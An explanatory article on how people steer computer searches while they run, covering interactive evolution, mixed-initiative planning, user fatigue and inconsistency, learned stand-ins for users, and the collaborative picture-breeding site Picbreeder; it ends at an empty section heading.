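# The limits of steering an AI's search or planning while it runs

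## What it means to steer a search while it runs

In computer science, a search generates possible solutions to a problem, called candidates, and compares them to find a good one. The rule or score for comparing candidates is the objective. Most search programs run from start to finish on their own, but a person can also step in partway. Steering is any human input that changes the course of a search before it finishes.

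Two older research fields have measured how well steering works. Interactive evolutionary computation (interactive evolution for short) breeds new candidates from those a person selects or rates highly. Takagi's 2001 survey of about 250 papers, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, traces the field to work by the biologist Richard Dawkins in 1986. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program both propose and change parts of one plan. Language models have since made the question practical for many more people, because they write out plans and long reasoning that a user may be able to read, edit or interrupt before the answer arrives.

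### Candidates, objectives and plans

Suppose a van leaves a depot, visits seven customers and returns. A candidate is an order of visits, and the objective is to minimize total distance. There are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 possible orders, and a computer can check them all in an instant. With 20 customers there are about 2.4 billion billion, and a computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years.

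Finding the best answer can still be possible when growth like this rules out trying every option. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes how mathematicians solved a route problem with roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes possible tours. One program built extremely good tours. Another used the cutting-plane method to calculate a minimum length for any tour, which proved that no tour was shorter than the one they had found.

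Most everyday programs accept a route that may not be the shortest. A common approach, local search, starts from some order of visits, makes a small change such as swapping two consecutive stops, and keeps the change if the route gets shorter. It can get stuck on a route that small changes don't improve. Suppose three of the seven customers live across a river with one bridge, and the current order runs near, far, far, near, near, far, near. The van crosses the bridge four times. Grouping the three far-side customers would cut that to two crossings, but it takes two swaps, and the first still leaves four crossings and may add distance. A program that accepts only shorter routes may therefore never make the second swap. A dispatcher looking at the map would quickly see that the far-side stops belong together.

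Planning is a search for a sequence of steps that leads from the present situation to a goal, so a full plan for the van would also cover loading, refuelling and the driver's break. *Help me make a dinner!* (Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2017) describes mixed-initiative planning as a person and a planner jointly navigating the space of all possible plans. Much of that space consists of partial plans, which fix some steps and leave the rest open. Some partial plans cannot be completed in any way that reaches the goal, and a planner cannot always detect this in reasonable time. A person can therefore spend effort improving a plan that could never have worked.

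A language model does something similar at inference time, while it is processing a request. Sometimes a surrounding program organises the search, as in the Tree-of-Thoughts method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The model proposes several next steps from a partial solution, an evaluator marks each result "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program drops the hopeless branches and expands the promising ones. The guide's example is to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. A branch that starts with 10 − 4 = 6 can continue with 13 − 9 = 4 and finish with 6 × 4 = 24. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) places such methods at the core of modern inference-time reasoning.

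The search can also take place within a reasoning trace, the text that many current models write while working towards an answer. In *TsuGO* (2026), researchers gave models Go problems without telling them how to search, then converted the traces into trees. The traces contained proposed moves, judgements of positions and switches from one line of play to another. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) applies a similar method to a two-player board game and finds the planning short-sighted. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) covers a wider range of activities and finds that leading models divide their reasoning in broadly similar proportions. Analysis and carrying out steps take the largest shares, and planning, exploration and checking make up much of the rest.

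The comparison with the van is limited, partly because a person can see every route the van program tries. Some companies publish only compressed summaries of their models' traces, and *TsuGO* does not treat such summaries as a complete record of the computation. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a small research model that reasons without producing any text, so nobody could have redirected its search by reading along. The model's probability was spread over several answers, then shifted towards one, and in 32% of cases the model switched from that answer to another.

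### Ways to steer

The dispatcher in charge of the van could steer its route in at least seven ways:

- Select or rate candidates: the program displays a few routes, the dispatcher picks or scores them, and the program builds new routes from the best.
- Restrict the search: the dispatcher freezes the part of the route that already looks good, and the program rearranges only the rest.
- Edit the plan: the dispatcher drags the stray far-side customer next to the other two, and the program carries on from there.
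- Change the objective: the dispatcher switches from distance to driving time, or adds a penalty for late deliveries.
- Send a correction: the dispatcher enters the fact that the bridge closes at four o'clock.
- Approve or reject: the program proposes a change and waits for a yes or a no.
- Stop the run: the dispatcher takes the best route so far and sends the van out.

These inputs carry very different amounts of information. A yes or a no can at best halve the set of remaining candidates, while rejecting one complete route removes only one order. If the right order existed only in the dispatcher's head, a program would need at least 13 yes-or-no answers to find it among 5,040, and at least 62 with 20 customers, even with perfectly chosen questions.

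Restrictions can rule out far more routes at once. Suppose the program may only swap neighbouring stops, and the dispatcher freezes the third stop and forbids the fifth and sixth from swapping with each other. No stop can move past the frozen one, so the first two stops have 2 possible orders and the last four have 12. That leaves 24 of the 5,040 routes. If the best route is not among them, the program can no longer find it. *Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) uses nearly the same illustration for its route-planning and scheduling tools, but gives the answer as 12, which seems to leave out the two orders before the frozen stop.

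Edits and rejections also seldom determine what should happen next. In Behnke and colleagues' cooking example, the user turns down a cream sauce. The planner could substitute the most similar sauce, which keeps the new plan easy to follow, or a simpler option that changes more of the plan. It is also unclear whether the user dislikes cream sauces in general or just does not want one tonight. A planner that carries out an instruction literally may produce a menu that nobody can finish on time. After several such instructions, there may be no plan that satisfies all of them, and either the planner or the user then has to drop one.

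Most of these inputs to a language model are text. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), for example, separates interruptions that demand a faster answer from those that change the task. In *Deep Interaction* (2026), users correct faulty steps in a model's reasoning and add guidance for later ones. Current models have no built-in way to accept such an edit, so the corrected text becomes input for another run, which is closer to restarting from a better point than to steering a run in progress.

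Research on language models also uses "steering" in a narrower sense. The method in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) adds a numerical adjustment to a model's internal state, word by word, to bring out a reasoning strategy chosen in advance. This differs from a person reacting to what a particular run has produced.

### Two reasons for steering

One reason to steer is to reach a better score on an objective that everyone accepts. The dispatcher who moves the stray customer wants fewer kilometres, which is what the program calculates. Klau and colleagues argue that people can help because they outperform computers at some things, including visual perception and strategic thinking. They wrote that in 2009, so the claim should be checked again for each new kind of machine. In principle, this is simple to do by comparing the distances with and without human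 help.

The other reason is to supply an objective that nobody has written down or can write down. Suppose the dispatcher puts a clinic first, adding four kilometres, because the only person who can sign for its parcels leaves at nine. The edit makes the route worse by distance, but anyone who knows about the signature would call it an improvement. Klau and colleagues point out that people often know much more about a problem than they can specify in advance. Specifying the objective is harder still for images and music, since, as Takagi observes, it may be impossible to write a formula for what a viewer or listener likes.

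Zhang, Pazour and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Human Enrichment and Refinement in Interactive Optimization*, call the two kinds search-oriented and problem-oriented. They reviewed 28 papers on the problem-oriented kind, where the person knows something the mathematical model lacks. In 21 of them, the person could only adjust values already in the model, such as the weight of one goal against another. In each of the 28, the person got the same type of question every time. With most of these systems, a dispatcher could have given punctuality more weight but could not have added the clinic's signature as a new rule.

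Which of the two reasons applies can change during a run. Takagi describes a nurse-scheduling system in which a head nurse finds a proposed schedule unacceptable, adds the missing constraint to the objective, and restarts the search. Ordinary scoring then covers that constraint. If no one can write down the missing part, the test needs human judges, ideally ones who don't know which run produced each result, and enough comparisons for a statistical test. Takagi urges the field to test this way even for art. Choosing the judges also takes care, because the person who steered knows best what they wanted but may be biased after spending an hour working toward it.

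### Fatigue, inconsistency and bias

Fatigue is the decline in a person's willingness or ability to judge well as they are asked for more judgements. Researchers can measure it by counting the rounds people complete before giving up, by using questionnaires, or by checking whether late judgements are slower and less reliable than early ones. Takagi puts the usual limit for interactive evolution at 10 or 20 generations, each a round of breeding and judging. With 20 candidates on the screen, 20 generations require 400 judgements, which a program measuring distances can make in a fraction of a second. *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2018) still lists reducing fatigue as one of the field's three lines of work.

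Inconsistency is disagreement between a person's own judgements, either over time or within one set of comparisons. To measure it over time, an experimenter repeats an earlier candidate unannounced and counts how often the verdict changes. Within one set, inconsistency shows up as a cycle, as when the dispatcher prefers route A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of them cyclic, so a person tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. A rate near that suggests the person has little stable preference.

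Some inconsistency in people's judgments seems unavoidable. Takagi notes that people judge each candidate against the others in the current generation, so the same candidate can get different marks in different rounds. *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* (Suga, Ogata and Sugano, 2008) reports an experiment in which preferences changed easily during interaction. These changes may do only modest damage, since simulations that Takagi cites, which used fluctuations measured in real people, suggest that evolutionary search still works well despite them. Some reversals also reflect new information, as when a cook asks for one sauce, sees that it requires a trip to the supermarket and then picks another. A repeat test therefore measures inconsistency only if the person has learned nothing relevant since the first test.

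Human bias of the search is a person's systematic steering of it towards some regions, whether this helps or harms. Unlike inconsistency, which tends to average out over many judgements, a bias keeps pushing the same way. Measuring it requires a record of the candidates each run visited. If steered runs keep serving the far bank first, and unguided runs from the same starting routes do not, the dispatchers are the likely cause, and comparing the final distances shows whether the habit helped. Behnke and colleagues describe how, in medical diagnosis, a physician's current explanation limits which new possibilities come to mind. This makes a hard problem manageable, but it can also hide the right answer.

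### The comparison with an unguided run

Suppose the dispatcher steers for ten minutes and the route ends up 12 kilometres shorter. That figure alone is not evidence that steering helped, because the program might have saved 15 kilometres on its own. A fair test compares the steered run with an unguided run, giving both equal time or computation. An unguided run is the same search from the same start without intervention.

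Guided and unguided searches can be compared by giving them equal time or equal computation. The processor may sit idle while the dispatcher studies the map, so if both runs get ten minutes, the unguided run will probably examine many more routes. A comparison in which both runs examine the same number of routes does not count the dispatcher's thinking time. A company that needs a route by eight o'clock should care about equal time, while one with a large computing bill may care more about equal computation. Klau and colleagues avoided relying on a single comparison by testing ten minutes of guided search against unguided runs of between 10 and 150 minutes on the same problems.

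The same care applies to language models, since extra computation at inference time can improve answers without human help. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes the usual ways of using that computation, such as exploring alternatives, checking intermediate steps and refining a candidate. If a model runs for another five minutes after a user's correction, some of the improvement may come from the added computation rather than the correction.

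Users' satisfaction is a separate measure. Klau and colleagues expect people to trust, justify and modify a solution more easily when they helped to build it, and Behnke and colleagues want users to feel that they reached the plan together with the planner. These are sensible aims, since a shorter route doesn't help if the driver refuses to follow it. But if taking part raises satisfaction by itself, people may be pleased with a steered result that is no better than the unguided one, or worse, and a satisfaction questionnaire won't measure whether the result improved.

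## One person choosing among evolving candidates

### The breeding loop

Interactive evolution began with drawings of branching figures. In 1986 Dawkins described a program that grew each figure, called a biomorph, from a short list of numbers. These numbers were the figure's genes, and they set how many branches it had and the angles between them. According to Takagi, Dawkins repeatedly chose a figure by eye and had the program mutate its genes to make slightly different figures. After enough rounds, the program produced insect-like figures that nobody had designed.

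Most of the systems in Takagi's survey run a fuller version of this loop. The program creates a first generation of candidates, usually at random, and displays or plays them. The person either selects the good ones or marks every candidate. The program then breeds the next generation from the winners, using crossover, which mixes the genes of two parents, and mutation, which changes a few genes at random. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with a candidate or gives up. Interactive evolution works like ordinary evolutionary search, except that a person replaces the formula that calculates each candidate's score, called its fitness.

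Choosing among evolving candidates suits people who can recognise what they want but cannot describe it. The University of Illinois' *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, a patent on interactive evolution, gives the example of Faceprints, an early system for building a suspect's face from a witness's memory. Its genes stand for types of nose, mouth, hair and so on, but the witness only rates each whole face out of ten for likeness and never has to describe individual features. If one high-scoring face has nose 3 and mouth 8, and another has nose 5 and mouth 1, their child might inherit nose 3 and mouth 1.

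The same loop has produced abstract pictures, jazz solos and hearing-aid settings. SBART, a drawing program in Takagi's survey, turns mathematical equations into images, displays 20 of them, and breeds the equations behind the ones a user picks. In a German project, three professional tasters steered the blending of five kinds of coffee bean towards a target coffee, and ended with a blend they could not tell from the target. That is fairly strong evidence for this kind of steering because, unlike most uses, the project had a target that the tasters could fail to match.

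In a test of lighting design, participants used three lights to light a computer-generated woman and create a particular impression, such as the debut of a villainous actress. They either placed the lights and set their brightness by hand or judged set-ups that a program bred. Takagi reports that using the program significantly benefited people with little or no lighting experience. It did not significantly benefit experienced designers, though they may still have benefited slightly. Takagi's explanation is that experienced designers know what they want and can produce it quickly by hand, while amateurs proceed by trial and error, which takes longer than choosing among bred candidates. The test compared the method with manual work rather than with an unguided program, because a program cannot search on its own for an impression that nobody has turned into a formula.

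### What twenty rounds can convey

Takagi gives 10 to 20 generations as the usual maximum, and *Visualization of EC Landscape to Accelerate EC Conversion* (Boschetti and Takagi) gives the same range for the number of candidates per generation. Fatigue limits the number of generations. Screen space limits how many pictures a person can compare, and memory limits how many sounds, since nobody can listen to 20 melodies at once. Takagi presents these figures as common practice rather than as a measured threshold, and later papers mostly repeat them, though *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (Takagi and Pallez, 2009) allows up to 30 generations. The limits are therefore a rule of thumb from people who had built many such systems, and they probably vary a good deal from task to task.

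A person can convey little information within those limits. Choosing one candidate out of 15 conveys at most log₂(15), or about 3.9 bits, where one bit is the answer to a perfectly balanced yes-or-no question. Twenty rounds therefore convey at most about 78 bits, just enough to fix 19 settings with 16 levels each. In practice, choices convey less. When 13 of the 15 candidates are obviously poor and the person hesitates between the other two, the choice conveys roughly one bit, so 20 such rounds convey roughly 20 bits.

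Rating all 15 candidates on a five-point scale conveys more information than choosing one, up to about 35 bits a generation. But it takes 15 decisions a generation instead of one, or 300 over 20 generations.

An unattended genetic algorithm (a common kind of evolutionary search) has no such limit. The University of Illinois estimates that even a moderately sized problem may need a few hundred to a few thousand evaluations. At ten seconds each, 300 judgements take 50 minutes and 3,000 take more than eight hours. According to the university's patent, fatigue sets in within an hour or two, and sometimes earlier, so a person might manage 300 judgements in one sitting but nowhere near 3,000.

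Interactive evolution can work because the person usually doesn't need one exact answer. Takagi points out that candidates a person cannot tell apart are equally good for the purpose, so the search only has to reach a region of acceptable candidates. If one candidate in a million would satisfy the user, finding one takes about 20 bits of information, or just over five choices among 15 candidates if each choice is perfectly informative. Some real tasks seem to allow this much latitude. In one project Takagi describes, children selected the Lego robots whose movements they liked, and nine robots and five to seven generations were enough to get interesting behaviour. Searching for one particular face is harder.

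People can also do more in each round than choose among candidates. In another face-building system, users could lock a feature that already looked right, so that breeding did not change its genes. Each round took them 30% longer, but they finished sooner overall, and Takagi reports that the faces came significantly closer to the target.

Boschetti and Takagi went further and let a person point to where the program should look next. The program had to find 12 numbers describing the position and shape of three dense bodies of rock, using gravity measurements taken at the surface. It showed its candidates on a flat map, placing similar ones close together and colouring each by how well it matched the measurements. The person clicked on a promising spot, and the program added a candidate from there. In eight pairs of runs, each pair with the same starting point, the steered run ended with the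 smaller error every time. If steering made no difference, that would happen about once in 256 tries. Steering cut the final error from 0.31 to 0.23 in one pair, but only from 0.21 to 0.20 in another. Both kinds of run got 20 generations, so the comparison leaves out the time the person spent studying the map. That time matters less in geology, where calculating how well a single candidate fits can be slow.

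### Drifting marks and circular choices

All these figures depend on the program interpreting the person's answers correctly. Inconsistent answers undermine this, whether marks drift over time or choices form a cycle. Drift can make marks unreliable without anyone noticing, because the program rarely shows the same candidate twice, but a cycle is visible as a contradiction in the recorded comparisons.

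Opinions differ on how much damage this does. Takagi is fairly unconcerned, because simulated searches coped well with measured human fluctuations. The University of Illinois takes it as a premise in its patent, without testing it, that any interactive procedure, however efficient, will fail to find high-quality solutions if the user cannot judge consistently.

The two positions are partly compatible. When a user's choices fluctuate around a steady preference, some bad candidates get too many offspring and some good ones too few, but later rounds can repair much of that. If the user has no steady preference, the search has none to find. Neither position includes a threshold between these cases. The Illinois group also had a particular reason to worry. Its method draws far more conclusions from each answer than ordinary interactive evolution does, so a wrong answer leads to more wrong conclusions.

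Fatigue and inconsistency also make each other worse. The University of Illinois notes in a summary of its invention, *Active Interactive Genetic Algorithms*, that users often have to compare rather similar candidates, which frustrates them and makes their judgements less consistent. A successful search produces more of these comparisons as it goes on, because breeding from the winners makes the candidates more alike. The hardest choices therefore tend to come last, when the person is most tired.

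### A learned stand-in for the user

The Illinois remedy, which Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005), in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, introduced, is to learn from the person's choices and let the program search on its own between questions. The group calls the result an active interactive genetic algorithm. It works like this:

1. The program creates a small set of random candidates, say eight.
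2. The person compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and answers "the first", "the second" or "equal or don't know" each time. With clear winners, eight candidates take seven comparisons.
3. The program records the answers as a graph, with an arrow from each winner to the loser.
4. It looks for cycles, breaks any that it finds, and derives an order of all the candidates from the remaining arrows.
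5. It fits a formula that predicts a candidate's place in the order from its genes. This formula is the synthetic fitness.
6. It runs an ordinary evolutionary search on the synthetic fitness, without asking the person anything.
7. It puts four of the new candidates that this search suggests together with four old ones, and goes back to step 2.

Suppose three pictures differ only in brightness. On a scale from 0 to 10, A is 2, B is 8 and C is 5. The person first prefers A to B, then B to C, and finally C to A. The arrows now lead from A to B, then to C, and back to A, so the program has found a contradiction.

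To derive an order, the program counts how many other candidates each one can reach by following arrows forwards, and how many can reach it. In the cycle, each picture reaches both of the others and both reach it, so all three tie and there is no order to learn from. The program therefore removes the oldest judgement, which is A over B. B now reaches two pictures and none reach it, C reaches one and one reaches it, and A reaches none while two reach it. Subtracting the second count from the first gives scores of 2 for B, 0 for C and −2 for A, so the order is B, C, A.

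If the program gives these pictures 3, 2 and 1 points, a straight line that rises with brightness fits the scores exactly. The line predicts 3.7 points for a picture with brightness 10, which is brighter than any the person has seen. The search in step 6 will find such pictures, and the person will see some of them in the next round.

The outcome depends heavily on which judgement the program drops. If it dropped B over C, or C over A, the best-fitting line would slope the other way and the program would start breeding the darkest pictures it could make. Dropping the oldest answer makes sense when the person has changed their mind, but if the latest answer was a mistake, the program discards a good judgement and keeps the bad one. The University of Illinois lists alternatives, such as weighing the conflicting answers by probability or asking the user to resolve the conflict.

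Some ways of learning to score candidates would not work here even if the user were perfectly consistent. One older approach estimates a new candidate's mark by averaging the marks of its nearest neighbours. In the patent's example, candidates 40, 42 and 45 have earned marks of 40, 42 and 45, and the program has to estimate the mark for candidate 41. The average is 42.3, which wrongly ranks 41 above 42. An average also cannot exceed the highest mark in it, so this method can never predict that a new candidate will beat the best one the person has already seen. A fitted line can rank 41 correctly and predict higher marks than any given so far, as long as the person's preferences are simple enough for a line to describe.

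In the main result, the method cut the number of evaluations by a factor of three to seven. Even a sevenfold cut leaves about 430 of 3,000 evaluations. The result comes from one user with no experience of such systems, who completed ten runs at each of eight problem sizes. The user did not know the task, which was OneMax, a standard exercise in which the best candidate is the string of zeros and ones with the most ones. The baseline was calculated from theory for a simple genetic algorithm, not measured with a person. OneMax also suits the method unusually well, because each gene contributes separately and a straight-line formula captures the whole objective. The result is therefore good evidence that the method works when a preference is stable and simple, but much weaker evidence that it works for taste in pictures or music.

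In a second trial, listeners compared samples of synthetic speech to tune the program that produced them. Only 2 of 15 runs ended with contradictions in the graph, which the patent describes as a clear improvement on an earlier trial without the learned score. In *Efficient interactive weight tuning for tts synthesis*, Alías, Llorà and colleagues (2006) also credit the method with reducing fatigue by making users more consistent. But some of the improvement in consistency may arise because users who answer fewer questions have fewer chances to contradict an earlier answer.

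A graph without cycles doesn't show that the user is consistent. A single knockout tournament with clear winners cannot contain a cycle, because no loser plays again, so someone who answers the first seven questions by tossing a coin will look perfectly consistent. Contradictions can appear only when old candidates return in later rounds and the right pairs happen to meet.

Asking very few questions also gives the formula too little information. Ranking eight candidates completely takes at least 16 yes-or-no answers, so seven comparisons leave much of the order open. Goldberg and Llora (2009) found in their final report to the US Air Force, *Enhancing Command Communication and Innovation with SAINT*, that the model of the user fails below a minimum graph density, which is the share of all possible pairs that the person has compared. Seven comparisons among eight candidates cover a quarter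 of the 28 pairs, whereas 99 comparisons among 100 candidates cover 2%, so a program can't simply enlarge the population and rely on the formula to fill in the rest.

Replacing the tired user with a language model would not get rid of cycles either. In *Taming the Judge* (2025), researchers gave models pairs of answers to compare and found circular preferences at an average rate of 4.9%, and 6.7% for the worst model. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* proposes merging the comparison graphs of several model judges and then removing the contradictions, a repair similar to the Illinois one.

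### Easier questions

Another way to save effort is to make each judgement easier while still leaving all of them to the person. Few people can say whether a picture deserves 62 or 63 points out of 100, and Takagi reports that trying to decide is tiring. In a test with users, a scale with few levels, such as five or seven, reduced fatigue significantly. In simulations, the coarser scale slowed the search, as expected, but only after several tens or hundreds of generations, which is more than any user will sit through.

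Paired comparison shows the person only two candidates at a time. It is especially useful for sounds and films, where judging a whole generation means remembering the first melody while listening to the twentieth. A knockout among 16 candidates takes 15 comparisons, but only the winner's rank is reliable. The second-best candidate may face the best in the first round and be eliminated in the same round as the worst.

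Takagi and Pallez wanted an evolutionary method that needs only pairwise comparisons, and chose differential evolution. For each candidate, the program builds one challenger. It takes the difference between two other candidates, adds a fraction of that difference to a third, and combines some of the resulting settings with the original's. If two pictures have brightness 9 and 5 and a third has 6, adding half the difference gives a brightness of 8. The person then sees the original and the challenger side by side, and the one they prefer stays in the population. With 16 candidates, the person makes 16 comparisons per generation, so each judgment is easier but the number of judgments doesn't fall.

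The test used simulated users whose preferences formed a landscape with four overlapping peaks, described by 3, 5, 7 or 10 settings. With 16 candidates, differential evolution became significantly better than its three rivals after about 10 generations on the simplest landscape, but only after about 40 on the others, by which point a real user would have stopped. Takagi and Pallez thought it obvious that the method would be easier on users and left testing with people for later. Watanabe and colleagues provide a little evidence from real users. They used paired comparison to fit hearing aids, and found that people needed about as many generations as with the usual method but considered the comparisons easier.

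### One pick for a hundred candidates

Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, kept a population of 100 candidates and showed the user only nine. The user picked a favourite, and the program scored all 100 by their similarity to it. They call this fitness interpolation. It requires only a measure of how similar two candidates are, not a learned formula.

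They tested it on OneMax with strings of 100 digits and a simulated user who always picked the displayed string with the most ones. Every other string scored 100 minus the number of positions where it differed from the pick. If the pick has 60 ones, this scoring rewards a one in 60 positions and a zero in the other 40, so breeding spreads more ones than zeros. The next nine strings then tend to include a better pick.

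After 20 picks, the best strings had 70 ones on average, compared with 50 for a random string. A conventional interactive search, in which the user judged all ten candidates in each of 20 generations, did about equally well with 200 judgements. Quiroz and colleagues call this a tenfold reduction in the user's feedback, which is true of the number of decisions entered. But the user still has to look at nine strings for each pick, or 180 in total, compared with 200 in the conventional search. Whether that is less tiring depends on whether the effort lies in looking or in deciding, which the experiment couldn't test because its user was simulated.

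Picking one of nine strings twenty times conveys at most about 63 bits, so no method could reliably find an arbitrary string of 100 digits known only to the user. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal method could get about 93 of the digits right on average. Fitness interpolation's score of 70 is well below that, presumably because a user who picks among nine similar strings conveys much less than the maximum.

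Results improved when the program bred for several generations between picks, always towards the user's latest favourite. With ten generations per pick and nine randomly chosen candidates on display, the average rose to almost 79. Quiroz and colleagues present this as a benefit of asking less often, but runs stopped after 20 picks, so longer gaps seem to have meant more breeding overall, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The result still suggests that a program can make useful progress between picks. Asking for the worst candidate as well as the best helped a little when the user picked in every generation, but made results worse when the gaps were long.

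To imitate an unreliable user, Quiroz and colleagues added random error to the number of ones that the simulated user perceived in each string. These are the average numbers of ones in the best strings at the end of the runs:

| Typical size of the error (standard deviation) | Pick every generation, best nine shown | Pick every fifth generation, best nine shown | Pick every fifth generation, random nine shown |
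|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 76.3 | 77.2 |
| 1 | 68.1 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| 5 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 64.8 |

Small errors do little harm, which agrees with Takagi, but large ones remove almost all the benefit of the search. The best of 100 random strings usually has about 62 ones, and a user with an error of 5 did roughly as well as if they had just picked carefully from the first generation. This supports the Illinois view, at least for this method and this much noise. An error of 5 is large, since it equals the typical spread among random strings.

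The choice of which strings to display also mattered. When the program showed the nine highest-scoring strings, one bad pick filled the next display with near-copies of that string, and the user had little chance to correct the mistake. Showing nine random strings kept some alternatives in view. Showing the highest-scoring strings is therefore a poor choice when the user makes mistakes, even though it seems best if the user's picks are assumed to be correct.

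### When the person changes their mind

The errors in that test were independent of one another, whereas a real change of preference shifts many answers in a row the same way. Quiroz and colleagues give the example of someone who picks blue colour schemes for a few generations and then decides to try yellow. They see this as part of the exploring that interactive evolution is meant to support, not as a fault in the user. But a stand-in can then end up searching efficiently for something the person no longer wants.

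The Illinois method detects a change of mind only when new answers form a cycle with old ones. Suppose a user prefers the darker picture in ten comparisons, then comes to like light ones and picks the lighter picture in three comparisons of new candidates. The arrows form no cycle, so the graph keeps all 13 judgements. The synthetic fitness will probably still score dark pictures higher, and the program will breed more of them between questions. According to the university's patent, criteria can drift during a run, but the method mainly addresses fatigue and the lack of a formula.

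Fitness interpolation discards old preferences faster because it uses only the latest pick. One yellow choice gives yellowish candidates the highest scores. But by then, several generations of breeding towards blue may have removed most of the yellow genes from the population. A long gap between picks makes this more likely, so the setting that helped most with a steady user is risky with one who is still exploring.

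Real users have also been harder to predict than simulated ones in other ways. Takagi describes a system that arranged candidates on the screen in order of their predicted marks, so that users only had to compare neighbours. The predictions worked well in simulation, but a test with people found no significant reduction in fatigue. One reason Takagi gives for such difficulties is that users mark each candidate relative to others in the same generation, so a program that learns from earlier generations' marks learns partly from noise.

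*Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* compares several ways to predict a user's scores for designs of a tiny mechanical part. Four simple hand-written rules predicted the user's score 77% of the time and cut the user's effort by about half. Four machine-learning methods did well in validation tests but worse on the data from users, because people scored so differently. Such differences also limit the method of Henmi and colleagues, reviewed by Quiroz and colleagues, which starts each new user with the model of an earlier user who made similar choices. This helps in the early rounds if the two people want similar things, but can mislead the search if they don't. Picbreeder, a website where people continue from one another's pictures, spreads the judging over many users without predicting what any of them will choose.

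A program could check for a change of preference by repeating earlier comparisons, but repeats take up some of the limited rounds. If four of 20 rounds are repeats, the other 16 choices, each from 15 candidates, convey at most about 63 bits about new candidates instead of 78. If a repeat contradicts an earlier answer, the program can't distinguish between a slip, tiredness and a change of preference without asking the person.

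## Picbreeder: many people steering without a shared goal

A search that depends on one person's choices ends when that person gets tired. Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007 and closed around 2016, let anyone continue a search that someone else had stopped. It is the best-known case of collaborative interactive evolution, in which several people steer the same evolutionary search. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes how the site worked and what its first three years produced.

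### Pictures drawn by small networks

A Picbreeder user saw 15 pictures, selected one or more as parents, and got 15 new ones. Each picture was drawn by a small neural network, a set of simple functions joined by weighted connections. The network calculated each pixel's hue, saturation and brightness from its x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre.

Networks like these easily produce regular shapes. The bell curve e^(−x²) has the same value, about 0.78, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so a picture built on it has matching left and right halves. A sine wave produces stripes. Mutation changed the weights and occasionally added a function or a connection, so the pictures could become more complex. A new function that takes its input from a symmetrical part of the network can also produce a symmetrical pattern, so an early feature could persist through many later changes.

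When Secretan and colleagues replaced the user's choices with random ones for similar numbers of generations, the resulting pictures had structure but didn't look like anything, whereas users of the site bred recognisable faces, fish, insects and landscapes. The random runs are the closest thing to an unguided run in the original study, although the researchers compared the two sets of pictures only by eye.

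### Continuing where someone else stopped

Earlier collaborative systems mostly pooled people's votes. The Living Image Project, for example, needed 300 votes for each new generation. After 14 months and 8,346 votes it had produced only 25, and voters who wanted different things had no way to coordinate.

Picbreeder let people build on each other's pictures without pooling their votes. A user who liked a picture published it, and anyone could then branch it by starting a new search from a copy. The original stayed on the site, so two people could take it in different directions. In one example, a user spent 40 generations breeding a landscape from scratch. Turning it into a different landscape took only 14 more, because the shoreline and skyline were already there.

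The surviving record covers 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) calculate from it that the median session lasted 11 generations and the mean session 22. About 71% of sessions lasted 20 generations or fewer, so most people stopped roughly where Takagi's rule of thumb would predict, though some must have stopped because they were satisfied. Others continued breeding from the published pictures, and by 2010 the average published picture had 151 generations behind it, according to Secretan and colleagues. At 22 generations per picture, the record represents about 214,000 rounds of choosing, which would have taken one person almost 600 hours at ten seconds a round.

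Users shared this work very unevenly. By 2010 a single user had published over 2,500 of the site's roughly 7,500 pictures, and the ten most active users had published more than half of the top-rated ones. Most visitors only looked at pictures. Picbreeder therefore avoided user fatigue partly by dividing the work and partly by attracting a few people who seldom tired of it.

The evidence that the extra generations made the pictures better is weaker. Secretan and colleagues point out that 98% of the 763 top-rated pictures took more than 20 generations in total, which is more than a single user usually completes. But so did most other pictures on the site. Top-rated pictures averaged 154 generations, compared with 151 overall, and the correlation between a picture's generations and its rating was only 0.088. Pictures bred for longer tended to have larger networks, so branching allowed more complexity,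 but users did not reliably prefer more complex pictures.

### A car from an alien face

The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, began breeding from a picture that resembled an alien face. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, the round eyes happened to move lower and began to look like wheels. Stanley pursued that resemblance and ended up with a sports car. He thought that trying to breed a car from scratch might never have succeeded.

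Here, human bias helped the search. People are drawn to pictures that look like something, and they readily change their minds about what a picture looks like. A program that scored candidates by their resemblance to a car would probably not have kept the face. The site's best-known picture, a skull, has a similar history. Its ancestors over 74 generations included shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

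A preference for symmetry probably helped as well, because many familiar objects are symmetrical and the networks tend to pass symmetry on to their descendants. The same preference would hinder a search for irregular shapes.

Popularity was a poorer guide. Top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general, so breeding from popular pictures helped. But this also implies that only about 37% of top-rated pictures had a top-rated parent. If the site had kept only top-rated pictures, it would have discarded the parents of most later ones. This is partly why its front page showed some random pictures.

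All these histories trace a success backwards. The site's statistics leave out searches that users abandoned, so nobody knows how often someone followed an interesting shape and got nothing.

### The same pictures as targets

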